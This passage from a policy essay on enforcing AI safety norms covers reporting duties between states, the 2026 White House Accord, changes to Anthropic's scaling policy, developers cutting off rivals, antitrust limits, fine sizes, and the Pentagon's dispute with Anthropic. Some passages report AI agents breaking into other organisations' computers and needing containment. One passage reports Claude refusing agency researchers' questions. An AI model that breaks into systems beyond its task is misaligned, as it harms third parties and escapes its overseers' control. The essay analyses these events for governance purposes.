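Neither state can punish a breach of a shared norm until the two have agreed on one specific enough to break. A duty to report, within perhaps three days, any AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country would be a better place to start than human control over military AI, where violations are hard to see. The victim will often notice the break-in, as Hugging Face did before it knew whose agents were responsible. Failing to report it would then be the breach, and the victim's records could help to prove it. Both governments could send their reports through the incident channel.

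They would also need someone other than the accuser to decide what happened. In the Moonshot case the American government made the accusation, held the evidence and proposed the penalty. A joint panel of engineers could examine account records or server logs in confidence and publish only its conclusion. If the panel could act only when both governments agreed, the accused would block it, so some of its members would have to come from other countries.

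The United States can threaten to take away a Chinese developer's access to American computing only if the developer has access to lose. Suppose that access is worth 10 to the developer. If the developer keeps it by following the norm and loses it by breaking the norm, the penalty is 10. If Washington withholds nine-tenths of it whatever the developer does, the most it can still threaten to take is 1. Because the November rule requires a licence and doesn't impose an outright ban, BIS could in principle license computing for Chinese developers that accept the reporting duty, and revoke the licences of those that break it. Many in Washington would oppose this because it would give a rival more computing power than it has now.

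Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models in China, so Beijing has little market access to withdraw from them. It could restrict mineral exports again, but that would mainly hurt car makers and chip companies that had nothing to do with the breach. If a laboratory hid its own incidents, a more closely matched penalty might be to stop sharing technical details of Chinese incidents with it.

Finally, each government would have to accept penalties imposed by the other. If an American laboratory's agents broke into a hospital network in Shanghai and the laboratory did not report it, Washington would have to let Beijing impose the agreed penalty and not retaliate. Nothing Trump said in September suggests he would. Either government could make its acceptance more believable by first fining one of its own laboratories for failing to report an incident.

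## Punishing companies: regulators, customers and rival developers

Safety norms ought to be easier to enforce against domestic companies than between rival states, because punishing a company at home carries little risk of war or trade retaliation. However, the best-known American agreement on AI safety in 2026 contains no penalties.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text, which describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities during training and deployment, and make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor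 should check it again. A committee of the board should receive the reports and see that someone fixes the problems.

The Accord imposes no penalties, puts no agency in charge and sets up no certification, as The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. Luiza Jarovsky, who writes on AI governance, noted that it leaves "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined, according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. A former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States made a similar complaint in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signers say they "will" hold regular meetings, but they only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls, so nobody can prove that a company broke that commitment.

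The text is a little firmer than this suggests, because the signers also wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". That might matter legally, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, as Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026). But the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It usually obtains an order, and can seek fines if the company violates it. The FTC may also be unwilling to act, since its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has called the laboratories' safety campaign a strategy for locking out competitors, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*.

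In December the signers agreed to deadlines of 31 December 2026 for forming the internal teams and hiring auditors, and 31 January 2027 for having minimum standards for their controls (Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Anyone can check whether a company has an auditor on 1 January, so it is now possible to break the Accord. A company could still comply by hiring a lenient auditor. Congressman Ro Khanna wants the auditors to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders (The News' *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*). That would give somebody outside the company a reason to act on what the auditors find.

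President Biden obtained a similar voluntary pledge in 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped to write it, told the reporter David Sanger that the people who wrote it knew pledges alone would not be enough (Sanger, 2026, in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*). Biden followed the pledge with an executive order, which Trump later revoked.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a more demanding promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards had not kept up with their abilities. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Instead, the company promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

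Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it would help nobody if the company stopped training while its competitors continued. The race model discussed earlier partly supports his argument, because in that model a safe developer loses the whole prize to an unsafe one. But competitors were always likely to continue, and a promise to pause has little value if it lapses once pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic received some criticism for the change but, as far as is publicly known, faced no penalty.

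The new condition also lets developers keep racing without breaking their promises. Suppose three developers each promise to pause when their safeguards fall short, but only if they are at least six months ahead. If the leader is four months ahead, none of them has to pause, however dangerous the models are. Each company also judges its own lead, and can usually find a measure on which a rival is close behind.

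A promise conditional on what others do can work better, even if no outsider punishes a breach. As in the pledge model discussed earlier, a developer that breaks its promise loses its rival's restraint, and the prospect of that loss deters a breach as a fine would. This requires fast and reliable inspection, which embedded evaluators might provide and which Anthropic didn't have in February.

California law now gives such promises some force. Under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and can face a civil penalty for not following it. The developer may still change the framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The law therefore roughly follows the first section's distinction between breaking a promise and openly withdrawing it.

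### What a leading developer can do to a rival

A leading developer can refuse to sell a rival access to its models without waiting for a regulator to act. How much this hurts the rival depends on what else it can buy. Suppose access to the best coding model is worth 10 to the rival and the second best is worth 9. The rival loses only 1 if the first developer alone refuses, because it can switch to the second best model, but it loses 10 if both developers refuse.

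Losing cloud service would usually hurt more, because a company can't easily move a large training run to another provider partway through. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all rent out computing power and develop AI models themselves. A provider that cut off a developer would lose a very large customer, so it would need a strong reason to act. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the Accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The pledge therefore leaves out one of the companies best placed to punish a breach.

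Developers can also stop sharing research with a rival or exclude it from joint bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, through which the largest laboratories exchange information about threats. These penalties are mild, and they hurt least when the target cares little about safety research.

The easiest option for a developer is to report its rival publicly and leave the punishment to customers and regulators. A competitor often has the technical skill to spot a breach before an official would. But it gains if people believe the accusation, so outsiders will want to see logs, account records or a test they can repeat.

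### Four cut-offs

Developers have cut off or restricted other companies' access several times since 2025. The table lists the reasons they gave separately from what they stood to gain.

| Cut-off | Stated reason | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Windsurf, June 2025 | Scarce computing power and Windsurf's expected sale to OpenAI | Not supplying its main rival |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2025 | Breach of its terms of service | Hampering a competing product |
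| Anthropic and Chinese-owned companies, September 2025 | National security and copying of models | Hampering competitors, at a loss of revenue |
| OpenAI and Cursor, August 2026 | Cursor's purchase by SpaceX | Not supplying the owner of Grok |

Windsurf makes a coding tool that ran partly on Anthropic's Claude models. When the press reported that OpenAI was going to buy Windsurf, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to the models with less than a week's notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. The sale fell through, another company bought Windsurf, and Anthropic restored the access, though Windsurf's own conduct had not changed.

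The August 2025 case looks more like enforcement, because Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking a rule. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products, and it said that OpenAI's engineers had been using its coding tools shortly before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models is standard practice. The rule protects Anthropic's business, so this was an ordinary commercial penalty. But Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, and the two companies published tests of each other's models later that month. Other developers would do well to copy this exception, because it protects the safety testing that a safety norm is supposed to encourage.

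In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by firms from China and other unsupported countries, wherever they operated. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Accepting that loss makes it easier to believe that Anthropic acted for security reasons. But Anthropic also wrote that these companies could use its models to compete with it, so security wasn't its only motive. Because the restriction was based on ownership, a Chinese-owned company couldn't regain access by being careful.

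OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (August 2026) that it would end Cursor's access, and proposed 12 November as the date. Cursor, another coding tool, had been a customer of several laboratories. Its new owner, SpaceX, develops the Grok models, so OpenAI would have been supplying a direct competitor.

The cut-offs show that leading developers can punish other companies quickly and without going to court. But none of these four targets lost access because it had released an unsafe model or skipped a test, so other companies would mostly learn to avoid being bought by a supplier's competitor.

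### When rivals punish together

A joint cut-off would hurt more than a single one, but it may be illegal. Under American law a company can generally choose its own customers, though monopolists face stricter rules. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and courts have long been hostile to joint boycotts by competing companies. A company harmed by an illegal boycott can recover three times its losses.

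The idea of laboratories enforcing their own norm is uncomfortably close to a scheme that the US Supreme Court ruled against in 1941. In the 1930s the Fashion Originators' Guild, a group of American dress designers and manufacturers, refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of its members' designs. It had investigators to find the copies and a tribunal to hear appeals. The court held that even if copying was wrong, this didn't entitle competitors to organise a private system of punishment.

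Safety is not an automatic defence under antitrust law either. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Laboratories that agreed to release models more slowly would have to avoid relying on the same argument.

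In 1985 the US Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative of office suppliers had not automatically broken antitrust law by expelling a member. It said courts should weigh the effects of an expulsion unless the group has market power or controls something the member needs to compete. A joint safety body might well control something its members need, such as a test that large customers require. Its members would have a stronger legal position if the body published its criteria, admitted anyone who met them, heard appeals, and let each company decide for itself whether to deal with a violator.

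The legal risk also applies to agreements to slow down. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see them as agreements to restrict output or innovation, and says existing exemptions such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act offer only partial protection. That law makes courts weigh the benefits of a qualifying joint research venture, and limits damages to actual losses if the venture has notified the government, but it doesn't make a boycott legal.

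Trump told reporters that the Accord's signers would be "policing each other", as Sanger reported. They can test one another's models and publish the results, but they could be taken to court if they jointly cut off a signer that failed. Only Congress could give them a full exemption.

### Companies and countries that won't slow down

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for government help with this problem in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI was advancing faster than safety work and proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

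To deal with companies that refuse, Amodei asked governments to require the first step of every frontier company. He also prefers regulation for pacing, because it would cover "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", in a passage quoted by The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. For countries that refuse, he relies mostly on denying them technology. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restrictions on sending advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, better protection against theft, and action against unauthorised distillation.

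These measures against China have the same weakness as the American chip rule discussed in the previous section. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". China would then face the controls whether or not it slowed down, so they give it no reason to slow down. Amodei might reply that the controls are meant to keep China behind, and that a Chinese government with fewer chips is less dangerous whatever it decides. That position is consistent, but his third step would still offer China little incentive to slow down.

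David Sacks, who chairs Trump's council of science advisers, replied that Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field and can slow down whenever they like. "Stop pretending you need anyone else's permission," he wrote, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He also objected to using the same evaluators to police competitors behind the frontier. His claim that the leaders can slow down has some merit, because a company with a year's lead can spend a few months of it on safety and still be ahead. But if the two leaders are level, the one that slows down first may lose its position to the other. Sacks then told them that the easiest solution was "for you to agree not to build it", but such an agreement might need the change in antitrust law he had just rejected.

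Others accused Amodei of wanting a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's appeal for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) treats the first step of Amodei's plan as a credible signal because it requires Anthropic to spend money and give up secrecy, whereas the other two steps would also bind its competitors. This reading seems fair, though a rule that binds competitors can still be good even if it benefits the company proposing it.

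Another criticism is that evaluators could do little if they found a breach. Amodei compares them to the supervisors inside large banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors only have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. Without that threat, an evaluator can publish a critical report or resign. The American Conservative adds that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for evaluation. An evaluator with that much to lose may hesitate to publish damaging findings.

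According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's state-run Global Times accused Amodei of trying to preserve American hegemony.

In November Amodei outlined a law that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over the development of its successors. The speed limit would work only if the penalty for exceeding it outweighed what a developer could gain by doing so.

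### Fines and what they would deter

Existing laws differ enormously in the size of their penalties.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general |
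| Illinois, AI therapy law of 2025 | $10,000 per violation | State licensing department |

The Illinois law covers a narrower danger than the others. It bans anyone from offering AI therapy in place of a licensed professional. The California and New York laws deal with catastrophic risk and require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York gives them 72 hours to report, and California normally gives them 15 days.

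Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $40 billion and expects a new model to bring in another $6 billion a year. If it skips the last month of safety testing, it can release the model a month early and take in an extra $500 million. The largest European fine would be 3% of $40 billion, or $1.2 billion. The developer would expect to lose money by skipping the testing only if it thought the chance of such a fine was above 500/1,200, or about 42%.

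A single Californian fine would be $1 million, or 0.2% of the gain. Even if the developer were certain to pay each fine, California would have to prove 500 separate violations to cancel the gain from the early release. New York, where the fine is higher, would have to prove 167.

The gain in this example is revenue, not profit. If running the model costs half of that revenue, the developer gains $250 million, and a 21% chance of the maximum European fine is enough to deter it. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and the Commission must take proportionality into account. Even a certain fine of a quarter of the maximum, $300 million, would be less than the $500 million in extra revenue.

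The European limit on fines rises with a company's turnover above €500 million. Below that, it is fixed at €15 million, which is 15% of a year's sales for a company with a turnover of €100 million, so a small developer could face a proportionally much heavier fine than a very large one. California avoids this by applying its main duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million, but its maximum fine is fixed, so it is the smallest share of revenue for the largest developers.

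Orders to restrict or withdraw a model may deter developers more than fines do. The Commission can issue such orders for the European market. If a regulator could take the developer's new model off sale everywhere for two months, the developer would lose $1 billion in revenue, twice what it gained by releasing early. The actual loss would be smaller because the Commission's orders apply only in Europe. But taking a product off sale removes the head start that tempted the company, and it doesn't require a court to estimate the risk in money.

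State laws with small fines are still useful if they make breaches visible. A company that files a false safety report might be fined $1 million and then lose a $100 million contract. The second loss depends on customers caring about the breach, which the law can't guarantee.

### Penalties after the 2026 break-ins

The agent break-ins of 2026 have led to investigations and lawsuits, but by early December no court or regulator had publicly imposed a fine for them. California's suit against OpenAI, described in the first section, is the most serious attempt to punish a company. A legal nonprofit had already sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face on the day of the Accord, according to Nautilus. AI Central reports that the FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over what they disclosed and how they contained their agents, and that the agency planned to compel executives to testify.

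OpenAI has lost money and time through its own decisions, for example when it announced in September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. Although no one imposed these losses, they may discourage carelessness at other laboratories. They could also discourage laboratories from looking for problems, since a developer that never looked for any in its model would have had no reason to hold it back.

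Sacks argues that the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably and that developers face heavy liability for damage. According to The News, safety advocates reply that liability laws apply only after the damage is done. Market punishment is also limited because customers mostly react to harm to themselves. A business that uses an AI coding tool will leave if the tool deletes its files. It has much less reason to leave because the developer's agents broke into somebody else's servers during a test, especially if the developer's next model is the best available.

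### A customer that punished caution

A powerful customer can also punish a developer for keeping a restriction on how its models are used. Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the US defence department in July 2025. In later talks, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes (Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026)). The talks failed, and in March 2026 the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let it stop its staff and contractors from using Claude in defence work.

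The department said that it couldn't depend on a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation, because it feared that a refusal then could lead to deaths. It told the court that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected that an operation under consideration would breach its terms of use (Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026)). There is also a democratic argument for the department's position, since voters can remove a government whose military policy they dislike but have no such power over a company.

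Anthropic argued that the department had used a security power against a company that posed no security threat. The department could have cancelled the contract and bought from someone else. Anthropic also argued that the law required malice, which nobody had found, and that the designation violated its rights to free speech and due process. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment.

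The courts have split on the two designations. On 27 August a federal court in California struck down one, finding that it went beyond what the law allows and was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The second law is broader, and the majority held that it requires no hostile intent. The majority found that the department had skipped mandatory procedures but that this made no difference to the outcome. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, it also concluded that the order resulted from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term and had nothing to do with the company's advocacy.

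On largely the same record, one court saw punishment for speaking out and the other saw a dispute between a buyer and a seller, so other developers have to guess which it was. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the September ruling, but the surviving designation remained in force. It applies to defence contracts, and contractors have to remove Claude only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. The injunction against the other designation also stands.

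The penalty didn't make Anthropic give up its limits, and the message to its competitors is mixed. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic in late February. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal ruled out mass domestic surveillance and protected human responsibility for the use of force. If those limits hold in practice, other developers may conclude that they can keep a restriction by negotiating it quietly. If the limits don't hold, the department has shown that it can replace a supplier that insists on them.

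A dispute like this also makes safety norms harder to enforce elsewhere. Suppose a developer would gain 1 unit by dropping a restriction, and expects to lose 1 unit from an angry customer if it keeps the restriction. Dropping it is then worth 2 units, so a regulator that wants to preserve the restriction must double the expected penalty. The regulator and the customer may even belong to the same government, which could more easily reduce the pressure on the developer by agreeing in advance which restrictions its departments will accept.
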